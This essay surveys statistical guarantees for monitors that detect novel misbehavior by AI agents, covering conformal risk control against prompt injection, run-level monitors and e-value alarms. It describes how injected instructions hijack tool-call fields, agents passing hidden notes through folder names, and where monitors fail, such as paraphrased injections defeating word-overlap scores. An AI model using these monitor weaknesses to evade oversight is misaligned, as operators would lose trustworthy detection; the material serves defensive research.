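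The error is therefore at least the smaller of π and (1 − π)/2 in at least one case. To catch 90% of the novel inputs, a learner has to flag 90% of the unseen inputs, which means a false-alarm rate of at least 45%.

The 50% figure applies when there are twice as many ordinary inputs as examples. With 100 times as many, the examples cover at most 1% of the ordinary inputs, and catching 90% of novel inputs would mean falsely flagging at least 89% of ordinary ones. Real agent traffic is closer to this second case because almost every run is new. Practical detectors avoid the problem by relying on the assumption that an unseen run is ordinary if it resembles known ordinary runs. The theorem shows that some such assumption is necessary.

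### Three assumptions that would work

Garov and Chaudhuri also found assumptions under which detection is learnable. The table gives their main results for data represented as lists of numbers, such as a language model's internal features. "Bounded" means that all ordinary data lie within a region whose size the operator knows.

| Assumption | What the detector accepts | Number of examples known in advance? |
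|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports only | No method works | – |
| A gap of more than τ between ordinary and novel data | Anything within τ of an example | Yes, if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, and a smooth density for either ordinary or novel data | Small cells that contain examples, or enough of them | Yes, if bounded |
| Disjoint supports, and a convex region of ordinary data | No method works in two or more dimensions | – |
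| The same, and ordinary data have a density | Everything between the examples | No, even if bounded |

If a gap wider than τ separates all misbehavior from all ordinary runs, a detector that accepts only runs within τ of an ordinary example misses no misbehavior. More examples then reduce its false alarms. The proof divides the region of ordinary runs into cells of diameter τ and calculates how many examples it takes to reach the cells that contain nearly all ordinary runs. If the region's diameter is ten times τ, about 900,000 examples are enough in two dimensions for a 1% false alarm rate with 99% confidence. In ten dimensions, the same formula gives about 5 × 10²¹. Real data may need far fewer because they usually occupy only a small part of the space, but the proof doesn't establish this.

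A gap between misbehavior and ordinary runs is plausible in some cases, such as when hundreds of agents write to each other through folder names and the features record those names. It is implausible for a login page that lacks one security check, because that page is probably closer to a correct login page than two correct pages are to each other. An operator can disprove a proposed gap by finding one known failure within τ of an ordinary run, but finding many failures farther away doesn't show that the next kind will also be farther than τ.

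**Smooth densities.** The next assumption allows ordinary and novel data to come arbitrarily close, but limits how fast a density can change. The condition, called Hölder continuity, is

|q(x) − q(y)| ≤ C·|x − y|^γ

where q is the density and C and γ are constants that the operator knows. Suppose it holds for the novel data in one dimension, with C = 2 and γ = 1. The novel density is zero at every ordinary run, so at a distance r from one it is at most 2r. An interval that extends 0.1 to each side of an ordinary run contains at most 2% of the novel data. Halving the interval cuts this to 0.5%, while covering the ordinary region takes only twice as many intervals. With narrow enough intervals, the total miss rate becomes as small as the operator likes.

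Assuming a smooth density rules out the single point in a gap, because a smooth density can't concentrate in a tiny place. But hundreds of misbehaving agents that follow the same posted instructions could produce nearly identical runs, which would form a sharp spike. The operator can't check whether the novel density is smooth without novel data. If the assumption is instead that the ordinary density is smooth, the operator has data on it, but finite data can't rule out gaps narrower than the spacing between examples.

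Smoothness also depends on how we describe a run. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that a reversible change of description can give the data almost any pattern of densities. Suppose 10% of runs last between 1 and 2 seconds and 90% last between 2 and 100 seconds, spread evenly within each range. The density per second is 0.1 at 1 second and 0.009 at 100 seconds, so the 100-second run looks more unusual. If we instead record the natural logarithm of the duration, the densities are 0.1 and 0.92, and the 1-second run looks more unusual. The constant C also changes with the description, so the operator has to justify both together.

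Fang and colleagues have a positive result under a different density condition, which requires ordinary and novel data together to fill the space with a density between two fixed limits. Novel data must then occupy every region that ordinary data leave empty. This assumption resembles the even spread that would turn open space risk into a miss rate, and it is just as hard to believe for agents.

If the region of ordinary runs is convex, everything on a straight line between two ordinary runs is also ordinary. The detector accepts the convex hull of the examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them, and it catches everything outside the ordinary region. The density condition rules out ordinary data that lie almost entirely on the region's edge. If nearly all the data lay on a circle, the hull of any finite number of examples would be a polygon inside it, and the detector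 would flag nearly every new ordinary run.

Convexity seems the least plausible of the three assumptions for agents. Runs that fall between coding runs and travel bookings need not be ordinary, and some could be harmful. A single known failure inside the hull would disprove the assumption. The method is also impractical when there are many features. With 4,000 features, the hull of 999 calibration runs has no volume, so the detector would flag every new run.

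All three results assume disjoint supports, an assumption that experts dispute even for images. Zhang and colleagues find it reasonable that no house number would ever appear in a dataset of animals and vehicles, though they call this "untestable". Le Lan and Dinh are skeptical, because adding the slightest random noise to the pixels makes the supports overlap. If the record of an agent's run always determines whether the run was harmful, harmless and harmful runs are disjoint by definition. Otherwise, the same record can belong to either group.

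### Real cases are not worst cases

Detectors often work far better than these theorems might suggest. Garov and Chaudhuri point out that their analysis judges a learner by its worst case, as if an opponent had chosen the distributions to defeat it, whereas benchmark distributions are not chosen that way. They suspect that average-case analysis would give more positive results but leave this to future work.

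Real machine-learning problems have structure. Nearby inputs tend to have similar labels, which is why learning works at all on familiar data. The classical no-free-lunch setting has no such structure. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) describes it as one in which every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, so known cases contain no information about any others. But the paper also argues that the structure of real problems does not determine what happens outside the familiar region. Two different processes can both be smooth and simple, and ordinary data may not be enough to tell them apart.

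This reply supports testing detectors on kinds of misbehavior that weren't used to build them, and placing some trust in good results. But good results don't guarantee that a detector will catch the next kind. A detector that catches 90% of incidents of each of nine kinds and none of a tenth has an average of 81% across the ten kinds, but it will miss the next incident if that incident is of the tenth kind. The average also depends on how common each kind will be.

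Bad cases can also arise without an opponent, although someone who knows the detector can certainly cause them. Insecure code is a common failure that nobody has to design, and the monitors that Feng and colleagues built on one mid-sized model nearly always missed it.

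## Assumptions and data that make a miss rate provable

The impossibility results apply to an operator who knows nothing about the new behavior. An operator can prove a miss rate with some information about misbehavior, such as a large unlabelled sample in which a known share of runs is harmful, a set of runs that people have labelled as harmful, or a log of incidents that shows how often a new kind appears. Each proof also assumes that future harm resembles the collected data, which may not hold for a truly new kind of harm.

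### Subtracting the ordinary runs

*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) uses two samples. The clean sample contains only ordinary cases. The mixed sample is unlabelled, and a known share π of it consists of "aliens", the paper's term for cases from categories absent from the clean sample. In a survey of freshwater insects, the paper's example, biologists may know roughly what share of the specimens belongs to new species without knowing which ones. For an agent, the mixed sample would be recent traffic.

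Take any threshold. Let f be the share of clean runs that score above it, m the share of mixed runs that do, and d the detection rate, which nobody can observe directly. The mixed sample consists of ordinary and harmful runs, so

m = (1 − π)·f + π·d

and therefore

d = (m − (1 − π)·f) / π

Suppose 10% of the mixed runs are harmful, and a threshold flags 2% of the clean runs and 10.8% of the mixed ones. Ordinary runs account for 0.9 × 2% = 1.8 of the 10.8 percentage points, so the other 9 must come from harmful runs. Since harmful runs are 10% of the mixed runs, the detector catches 9/10 = 90% of them, and we can calculate this without finding or labeling any harmful runs.

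The algorithm applies this formula at every possible threshold:

1. Train an anomaly detector on ordinary runs and score both samples. The clean runs need scores from a detector that did not train on them.
2. Treat each score that occurs as a candidate threshold, and compute f and m for it.
3. Estimate d from the formula.
4. Choose the highest threshold for which the estimated d is at least 1 − q, where q is the miss rate the operator is aiming for.

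Taking the highest such threshold keeps false alarms as low as possible. As in conformal tests, the guarantee holds even when the score is bad. With random scores, f, m and d are all equal, and the algorithm reaches a 95% detection rate by flagging 95% of everything.

### How many runs it takes

The formula divides by π, which magnifies sampling errors. If f and m are each wrong by up to e, the estimate of d can be wrong by up to e·(2 − π)/π. That is 19 times e when 10% of the mixed runs are harmful, and 199 times e when 1% are. A standard inequality says that in a sample of n independent runs, the chance that the observed share above some threshold is off by more than e is at most 2·exp(−2ne²). Combining the two gives Theorem 1 of Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues. If each sample has

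n > ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen threshold has a detection rate of at least 1 − q − ε.

If q, ε and δ are all 5%, the operator can be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of the misbehavior. The table gives the sample sizes.

| Harmful share of the mixed sample | Largest tolerable error in f and m | Runs needed in each sample |
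|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 points | about 7,900 |
| 10% | 0.26 points | about 315,000 |
| 1% | 0.025 points | about 35 million |
| 0.01% | 0.00025 points | about 350 billion |

The last row is the operator from the earlier example, who has 100 harmful runs in a million.

In practice the method needs much less data than the theorem requires. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues tested it on artificial data with nine features, where aliens had unusually high values in three or four. With a 10% share of aliens, 10,000 cases in each sample and a target detection rate of 98%, it detected 97.5% of aliens on average. In 95 of the 100 trials, it reached a rate that the theorem would guarantee only with about 860,000 cases. With a 1% share it detected 93.2%, and with only 100 cases in each sample, 71.0%. On six standard datasets with a target of 95%, the detection rate came close to it on three of the larger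 ones, and false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%.

### When nobody knows the share

An operator rarely knows what share of the traffic is harmful. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues prove that an upper bound on that share is enough, as long as the fraction of scores above any threshold is at least as large in the mixed sample as in the clean one. If the operator in the example assumed a 20% share instead of 10%, the formula would put the detection rate at 46%, when it is 90%. The operator would then lower the threshold further than necessary, which adds false alarms but no misses. Guessing too low is dangerous because the formula then overstates the detection rate. With an assumed share of 9%, it gives 99.8%.

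However, overestimating the share by 0.2 to 1 percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points on the six datasets. An operator with no idea of the share can use an upper bound of 100%, but the formula then reduces to d = m. Guaranteeing 95% detection then requires flagging 95% of all traffic, the same limit that the impossibility results gave.

Unlike labelled data, this method can cover harm that nobody has recognized, but only if that harm is already in the mixed sample. The proof assumes that aliens in the sample and aliens that appear later come from the same fixed distribution. If nine tenths of the harmful runs in the sample involve one kind of misbehavior and a tenth involve another, a detector could reach a 90% detection rate while missing every run of the second kind. A kind that first appears after the sample is collected contributes nothing to m, so the estimate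 of d contains no information about it. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues themselves say that such a guarantee "does not make sense" in adversarial settings, where somebody chooses the aliens.

Changes in ordinary work can also mislead the operator, because the formula counts every difference between the samples as an effect of misbehavior. Suppose 1% of the traffic is harmful and the detector catches none of it. Customers have brought new tasks since the operator collected the clean sample, raising the share of ordinary runs above the threshold from 2% to 3%. The formula then gives a detection rate of (0.99 × 3% − 0.99 × 2%) / 1% = 99%.

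### A budget for missed harm

If people have labelled some harmful runs, conformal risk control needs far fewer runs. It starts from a loss for each run at each threshold t. Here L(t) is 1 if the run is harmful and scores at or below t, so that the detector misses it, and 0 otherwise. Raising the threshold can only raise the loss. With n calibration runs and a budget β, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

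(1 + L₁(t) + … + Lₙ(t)) / (n + 1) ≤ β

The expected loss on a new run is then at most β, provided that the new run and the calibration runs are exchangeable. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, prove this for a finite list of thresholds that includes one low enough to flag everything. The argument is roughly this:

1. Imagine that we could also see the new run's loss. Let t* be the highest threshold at which the losses of all n + 1 runs add up to at most β(n + 1).
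2. The extra 1 in the rule assumes the worst about the new run. The operator's threshold is therefore never higher than t*.
3. A lower threshold can't raise the loss, so the new run's loss is at most what it would be at t*.
4. At t* the average loss is at most β, and the new run is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 runs. Its expected loss is at most β.

To guarantee a maximum miss rate, the operator has to calibrate on harmful runs only. With n harmful runs, the threshold must keep (1 + misses)/(n + 1) at or below that maximum. Suppose the maximum is 5% and there are 99 harmful runs. The rule allows four misses, since (1 + 4)/100 is 5%, so the operator sets the threshold just below the fifth-lowest score. A new harmful run from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of being missed. With 19 harmful runs the rule allows no misses, and with fewer than 19 no threshold satisfies it,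 because 1/(n + 1) is already above 5%. This is the conformal p-value with harmful runs as the reference instead of ordinary ones. The rule doesn't limit false alarms. If the fifth-lowest harmful score is at the median of the ordinary scores, the detector will flag half of all ordinary runs.

Calibrating on all runs gives a much weaker result. If 100 runs in a million are harmful, a detector that never raises an alarm misses all of them, yet its average loss is only 0.01%. That is well under a 1% limit, so the theorem still holds.

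### How a rare field can use up the whole budget

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem inside single tool calls. A call to an email tool has fields such as recipient, subject and body. In a prompt injection attack, somebody plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. It is often fine for such outside text to influence the body of an email, but it should never determine the recipient. The researchers therefore sort fields into roles, including "target" (where an action goes), "credential", "command" and "content". A field is violated if outside text changes it against the user's intent.

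Suppose the operator sets one budget for all fields. If role r makes up a share p of the fields and has a violation rate V, it contributes p·V to the overall rate. An overall budget of β therefore guarantees only

V ≤ β/p

Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the tests. A 1% budget allows 100 violations in 10,000 fields. If all 100 are in the 1,200 target fields, the violation rate there is about 8%. Rahman and colleagues also prove that a controller that receives only the overall loss cannot avoid this. They construct two situations that give the controller the same overall loss, one with every violation in a target field and one with every violation in a content field. To keep target violations below 1% in both, the controller has to hold the overall rate to 0.12%, which reduces the number of completed tasks even when no target field is ever violated.

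This dilution occurred on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks. With a 10% budget for whole calls by GPT-4o-mini, only 2.9% of all fields had violations, but every attacked target field got through.

Their solution is to apply conformal risk control separately to each role, giving each its own threshold and budget. A field's score is its similarity to the outside text minus its similarity to the user's request. The smallest budget is again 1/(n + 1), where n is now the number of calibration fields in that role. Each model had 145 to 531 target fields, enough for a 1% budget, but at most 22 credential fields, and some had far fewer. The researchers therefore had to pool credentials with targets and commands. The pooled guarantee has the original defect on a smaller scale, because credentials are a small part of the pool.

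Even a budget per role does not directly bound a miss rate, because it averages over attacked and unattacked fields. The difference is small in the benchmarks, where outsiders attacked 85% to 94% of the target fields. If they attacked only 1%, a 1% budget would hold even if every attack succeeded. Calibrating only on attacked fields makes the guarantee hold however common attacks are. The result still differs from a miss rate because the average includes attacks that fail to change the field, so the share of successful attacks that get through can be higher than the budget.

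### What the role budgets cost

Rahman and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs of six models from 2024 and 2025, mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office work, banking and travel booking while reading planted instructions. They compared it with simplified versions of existing defenses, including one modelled on PACT that applies a fixed threshold to each field.

| Defense | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed if flagged calls are rejected | Tasks completed if flagged fields go back to trusted values | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
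|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 35.1% | 0% |
| One budget for the whole call | 6.0% | 27.4% | 35.0% | 16.4% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 32.3% | 6.6% |
| One budget per role | 0.0% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 30.6% |

The role budgets stopped every attack, but with rejected calls the agents completed less than a third as many tasks as without a defense. This is partly because there were few calibration fields. With 145 fields and a 1% budget, missing a single violation brings the left side of the rule to 2/146, or 1.4%, so the threshold has to be low enough to flag every violation in the calibration set, including the one that looks most innocent. The score is also mediocre, with an AUROC of 71%. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so they could not observe whether an agent would have found another way to finish its task after a rejection.

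### Certificate or compliance

Rahman and colleagues used "certificate" only when the theorem applied, meaning that calibration and test fields were exchangeable or the operator had recalibrated on labelled data from the new situation. When they changed the model or the attack but kept the old thresholds, they reported whether violations stayed within the budget and called this "compliance".

The role thresholds stayed within the 2% budget in all eight changed conditions and in all 24 tests on a set of tools absent from calibration. They also stayed within it when an attacker tried several unfamiliar injections and chose the least detectable one that worked. But in the eight changed conditions, fixed thresholds per role did equally well without any conformal correction, so the robustness there came from using separate, strict thresholds for each role. These results are good evidence for the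 method, but they don't prove that it will stay within the budget on the next attack.

In another test, attackers got their chosen value into a field without that value appearing word for word in the text the agent read. The score relies on overlapping words, and removing the literal value lowered its AUROC to 39%, which is worse than guessing. After recalibration on labelled examples of this attack, violations got through in only 0.04% of target fields, but the role thresholds also blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields. More importantly, recalibration requires labelled examples of the attack, which an operator can't have for an attack that no one has seen.

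### Budgets for actions and for whole runs

Other researchers have applied the same rule to units larger than a field. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to individual taps and swipes by an agent that operates a phone. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies it to complete runs. Yu and colleagues' method, CARB, applies it to the part of a run that the agent completes before the monitor stops it. A variant, G-CARB, computes the same score from fewer of the earlier steps.

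| Method | Unit | What uses up the budget | What the budget can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | A proposed action | A harmful action that goes ahead | One disastrous action among many harmless ones |
| ToolChain-CRC | A complete run | An accepted run in which any step failed | A high miss rate when failures are rare |
| CARB and G-CARB | The part of a run before a stop | Any harm on a list fixed in advance | The same, and any harm that is not on the list |

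In CORA, a trained model scores the risk of each proposed action, and the agent proceeds only if the score is below a calibrated threshold. A 1% budget means that, on average, at most 1% of all proposed actions are both harmful and executed. If only one proposal in ten is let through, that budget allows 10% of the executed actions to be harmful. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee what Feng, Du and colleagues write, which is that a 1% budget keeps harmful actions to 1% of those the agent carries out on its own.

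On MobileRisk, a public test of phone agents, CORA caught 76% of the unsafe cases and wrongly flagged 54% of the safe ones. AutoGLM, an unguarded agent, recognized 44% and wrongly flagged 26%. CORA's lead over some other methods is harder to interpret. Its precision and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) cannot be compared with those of a method that uses a second AI model as a critic, because the published accuracy figures imply that half of the cases were unsafe in CORA's test but only about 5% in the other method's test.

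Yu and colleagues explain why a budget per action can fail. If every run has 20 actions and only the last is harmful, such as sending a private file to a stranger, then only 5% of actions are harmful even though every run causes harm. In their tests on AgentDojo, 13.3% of one model's runs caused harm without a monitor. A monitor with a 5% budget per action kept the harm rate per action at 2.7%, but 13.3% of runs still caused harm. With a 5% budget for whole runs, G-CARB reduced the share of harmful runs to 3.5%.

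Along with that improvement, the share of tasks that the agent finished without being stopped fell from 44% to about 17%. With a second model, the monitor stopped nearly every run. G-CARB is meant to reduce these stops by computing the score from only the earlier steps connected to the proposed action, such as the one in which the agent read the private file. On AgentDojo, an equally large random selection of earlier steps worked about as well.

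If a monitor's score can't distinguish harmful from harmless runs, limiting harm can require blocking many harmless runs. Suppose a share p of runs is harmful and the rest look identical to the monitor until the decisive action. To keep the share of all runs that end in harm at or below β, the monitor has to block that action in at least 1 − β/p of the harmless runs. If p is 20% and β is 5%, it has to block the action in at least 75% of the harmless runs.

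For ToolChain-CRC, Opoku and Banahene combine the risk scores of the steps, S₁ to S_T, into one score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)·(1 − S₂)·…·(1 − S_T)

S is high when a run has one very suspicious step or many slightly suspicious ones. A harmless run of 100 steps with a risk of 0.02 each scores 0.87, higher than a ten-step run with one step at 0.8 and the rest at 0. The guarantee still holds, but the monitor may stop many long, harmless runs. The theorem allows any dependence between the steps of a run and only requires whole runs to be exchangeable. This is an advantage over CORA and the role budgets, whose calibration data can contain several related actions or fields from one run.

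All of these guarantees depend on labels. G-CARB labels five kinds of event: leaks of private data, payments, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. If agents leave each other notes in the folder names of a software store, and this fits none of the five definitions, the measured loss is zero and the theorem still holds. Labelled harm can also stop being representative of future harm. If new kinds make up a share v of future harm, and the detector misses at most 5% of the known kinds, the total miss rate could be as high as 0.95·v + 5%, so an estimate of v would be useful.

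### How much harm is still unseen?

The simplest estimate applies when no new kind of misbehavior has appeared. Suppose an operator fixes a catalogue of known kinds, and the next n incidents all fit it. If a share v of incidents were of new kinds, the probability of this would be (1 − v)ⁿ. That falls below 5% when v exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with 95% confidence, v is at most 3/n, a result called the rule of three. After 300 incidents without a new kind, the limit is 1%.

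By the same arithmetic, a guarantee that holds with high confidence takes more data than one that holds on average. Rahman and colleagues' rule can meet a 1% budget on average with 99 calibration fields. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1% for one particular calibration set, they would need about 300 fields with no missed violations. They had about 91 credential fields, which supports a limit of roughly 3%.

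Incident logs usually do contain some kinds that have occurred only once, and these are informative. Suppose an operator has 400 confirmed incidents, of which 28 are the only one of their kind. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 for the problem of unseen animal species, puts the probability that the next incident is of an unseen kind at

M₁/n = 28/400 = 7%

where M₁ is the number of one-off kinds.

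The estimate relies on exchangeability, the assumption that the 400 old incidents and the next one were equally likely to occur in any order. The next incident is of an unseen kind exactly when it is a one-off, the only incident of its kind among the 401. Since it is equally likely to be any of the 401, the probability of this is the expected share of one-offs among them. The old incidents contain 28 one-offs and the new one can add at most one more, so (28 + 1)/401, or 7.2%, is a slightly cautious estimate.

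The estimate depends on how finely the operator divides incidents into kinds. It is 100% if every incident is its own kind and zero if they are all the same kind. It also depends on what counts as one incident. If the operator entered the attack on Hugging Face as 700 harmful runs of the same kind, the log would grow to 1,100 entries and the estimate would fall to 2.5%, even though the operator would have learned nothing about other kinds of harm.

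Undetected incidents cause a more serious bias. They are missing from the log, and they are probably not a random selection, since monitors and reviewers are best at noticing what they already know. Suppose another 100 incidents went undetected and each was the only one of its kind. The correct figure would then be 128 one-offs among 500 incidents, or 26%. The bias can also go the other way. If all 100 belonged to kinds that were already common in the log, the estimate would fall to 5.6%. An operator can't tell from the log which case is closer to the truth.

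New models and tools also break exchangeability, because they make new kinds of harm possible. The operator can at least check for this by counting how many recent incidents were the first of their kind when they happened. If 20 of the last 100 were, 7% is probably too low an estimate of the chance that the next one will be.

### Putting "something new" among the labels

*Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds the Good-Turing idea into a conformal classifier, which returns a set of labels that should contain the correct one with, say, 90% probability. An ordinary conformal classifier can list only labels that occur in its data, so if half of new cases have unseen labels, its set contains the correct label at most half the time. The paper adds a "joker" that stands for every unseen label, so the output for an incident might be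 "credential theft or something new".

The classifier leaves out the joker only if a test rejects the hypothesis that the label is new. The simplest test uses (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1) as its p-value. In the example this is 7.2%, so a test at the 5% level can't rule out a new kind, and every set contains the joker. With only 19 one-offs, the p-value would be just under 5% and no set would contain it. A better version counts only the one-offs that score at least as high as the new incident, where a high score means that an incident resembles the common kinds. If the new incident scores higher than all 28 one-offs, the p-value is 1/401 and the classifier can drop the joker.

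Xie and colleagues prove that the sets contain the correct label, or the joker if the label is new, with at least the promised probability. They tested this on photographs of celebrities, with between 2,000 and 6,000 labelled photographs and a target of 80%. Their method reached the target at every size. The ordinary conformal classifier fell short when it had few photographs, since many test photographs then showed people it had never seen. (They chose some settings from the data, which the proof does not strictly allow.)

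This is useful for sorting incidents that somebody has already found, but not for finding them. Suppose the operator applies it to a million runs, with "ordinary" as one of the labels and 28 kinds of harm that each appear once. The p-value for a new label is then at most 29/1,000,001, or 0.003%, whatever the run looks like. The classifier rules out a new label for every run, and it still meets its guarantee because new kinds are so rare. Xie and colleagues assume that new labels keep arriving at a rate that can be estimated from past data, and they distinguish this from detecting outliers from another distribution.

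### Calibrating on the one-offs

If incidents were exchangeable, the operator could prove a miss rate for new kinds of harm. Applying conformal risk control to all 400 incidents together would not be enough, because it bounds only the overall miss rate. With a 5% budget and new kinds making up 7% of incidents, all the allowed misses could be new kinds, which would put the miss rate among them at 5/7, or 71%. The same can happen to a rare role when one budget covers all fields.

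The operator can calibrate on the 28 one-offs instead. If the next incident is of an unseen kind, it joins the 28 as a one-off in the log, and each of the 29 is equally likely to have come last. If the operator sets the threshold just below the lowest score among the 28, the detector misses the new incident only if it scores lower than all of them. The probability of that is at most 1/29, or about 3.4%. The score must be trained without any of the one-offs, because training on them would make them easier to recognize than a kind that is actually new. Xie and colleagues take the same precaution and suggest training only on kinds that have occurred at least twice.

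This gets around the impossibility results by assuming that future surprises will resemble past ones. That is weaker than assuming they will resemble known kinds of harm, and it seems fairly reasonable when nobody is trying to evade the detector. But the method also requires a complete log. Suppose the monitor finds the half of new kinds that score high, and nobody ever notices the half that score low. All 28 one-offs in the log then come from the high-scoring half, and the operator computes a miss rate of 3.4% when the true rate for new kinds is about 50%.

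To avoid this, people would have to review randomly selected runs, whatever their scores. If 100 runs in a million are harmful, reviewers would find about one harmful run for every 10,000 they read, assuming they recognize it.

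## Guarantees over long runs and streams of runs

The thresholds so far limit the errors of a single test. But a monitor may test every step of a run, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. If a run has 200 steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

so the monitor flags 87% of ordinary runs. Neighboring steps often have similar scores, which lowers the figure, but the operator can't know in advance by how much.

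The simplest fix is to divide the 1% among the steps. If the monitor tests each of 200 steps at 0.005%, the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most 1%, however the steps depend on one another. But with n calibration points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so testing at 0.005% requires at least 19,999 points, each from a different run.

### One score for the whole run

Scoring each run by its most unusual step avoids most of this penalty and also handles dependence between steps. Each run is then one test, so 99 calibration runs are enough for a 1% false-alarm rate on average across calibration sets. The monitor can raise an alarm before the run ends, because the run's highest score passes the threshold as soon as one step's score does. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) and *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026)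 both calibrate alarms over whole runs. Under *E-valuator*'s rule, an operator needs at least 299 ordinary runs to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for one particular calibration set is at most 1%.

Limiting false alarms over a whole run requires a higher threshold than limiting them at a single step. Suppose the scores of ordinary steps are independent and follow a normal distribution. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the threshold is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean for a single step and 3.9 for the highest score among 200 steps. A harmful step that scores on average 3 standard deviations above the mean exceeds the lower threshold 75% of the time and the higher one only 19% of the time.

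The false-alarm rate also depends on run length. If half of all runs have 10 steps and half have 200, a 1% rate overall means about 0.1% for the short runs and 1.9% for the long ones. The long runs raise the threshold, so harm in a short run has to score higher to be detected.

Using only the highest score also discards evidence that repeats across steps. If all 200 steps in a run score one standard deviation too high, the highest score passes the threshold in only 32% of such runs, while the sum of the scores would flag nearly all of them. To use this repeated evidence, Sadhuka and colleagues estimate at each step how much more probable the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. They calibrate their threshold on the highest value this ratio reaches in each successful run.

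The tests used agents that answer questions using tools, where a failure is a wrong answer. On one dataset, with a false alarm rate of up to 40% allowed, the highest raw score caught 36% of failed runs and the accumulated ratio caught 78%. The comparison is a bit unfair to the raw score, because its actual false alarm rate was only 12%, while the ratio's was 31%. On a mathematics dataset, with up to 30% allowed, the ratio stopped failed runs after 5.5 steps on average, and every other method took at least 6.8.

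Schirmer and colleagues found the opposite about delay. In their tests on mathematics, a simple threshold raised its alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, much earlier than the accumulating monitors. They averaged each monitor's delay only over the failures it caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases late looks slower. The accumulated ratio caught the most failures in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers, while the simple threshold caught the most in a set of single replies, using a detector trained for that purpose.

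Learning the ratio requires labelled failures, which an operator doesn't have for novel misbehavior. But evidence can also accumulate without them.

### Evidence that can be checked at any time

Imagine a gambler who starts with a capital of 1 and bets, step after step, that a run is not ordinary. The bets are fair if the run is in fact ordinary, meaning that each one multiplies the capital by a factor that averages 1, whatever happened before. Statisticians call such a capital a test martingale. Its value at any moment is an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 for ordinary data. Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck:

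P(the capital ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

The reason is that stopping early can't make fair bets profitable. If the gambler stops as soon as the capital reaches 100, the final capital still averages at most 1. If the chance of reaching 100 were above 1%, that average would be more than 1. A monitor that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every step and nobody knows how long the run will be.

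*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that ordinary p-values become invalid when the decision to stop depends on the data, whereas one can multiply e-values from successive rounds. The bets behind the e-values may also change in response to earlier results, as they do in *Betting on Moments* (2026), provided that each bet remains fair.

One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p), where p is the p-value of the current step. This factor averages 1 if p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Here is a run of seven steps:

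| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Factor | 0.63 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Capital | 0.63 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 35 | 122 |

The monitor raises an alarm at step 7, although no single step has a p-value below 1%.

The gambler loses nearly all the capital during a long quiet period. With this bet, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary step, to around 10⁻⁸⁴ after 1,000 such steps. If every step from then on had a p-value of 0.04, an alarm would take 216 steps, compared with six from a fresh start. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) discuss remedies in *Retrain or not retrain*. One of them, the CUSUM procedure, raises an alarm when the capital has grown a hundredfold from its lowest point so far, which would take six steps at the same p-value.

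However, the guarantee becomes weaker. The monitor will now eventually raise a false alarm, and the theorem ensures only that the average wait for one is at least 100 observations. To increase that minimum to a million, the operator has to wait for the capital to grow a millionfold, which takes 16 steps in the same example.

As with single tests, validity does not guarantee power. Vovk and colleagues ran these procedures on wine data that switched from white wines to red partway through. With a threshold of 100, the median delay in detecting the switch ranged from 29 to 720 red wines, depending on the score.

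### Reusing one calibration set

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. P-values that all use the same calibration set do not meet this condition. If the calibration scores happen to be low, the gambler profits from that same chance error repeatedly. If each bet multiplies the capital by 1.01 on average instead of 1, the expected capital grows by a factor of about 20,000 over 1,000 observations.

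Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measured the effect on streams of jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a model produce harmful answers. A betting test with a nominal error rate of 5% raised alarms on about 18% of the streams that contained nothing new. Raising every p-value to allow for an unlucky calibration set restores a guarantee, but with 999 calibration points and one known source, this adds 4.3 percentage points to each p-value. The average factor on ordinary streams then fell to 0.78, so the gambler lost money fast and the test became very cautious.

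Another remedy is to add each new score to the reference set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if the monitor ranks each new score among all scores up to that point, and the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent. The p-value of the 500th run depends on its score's rank among the first 500. Later p-values don't depend on the order of the first 500 scores, so they give no information about which of those scores came last.

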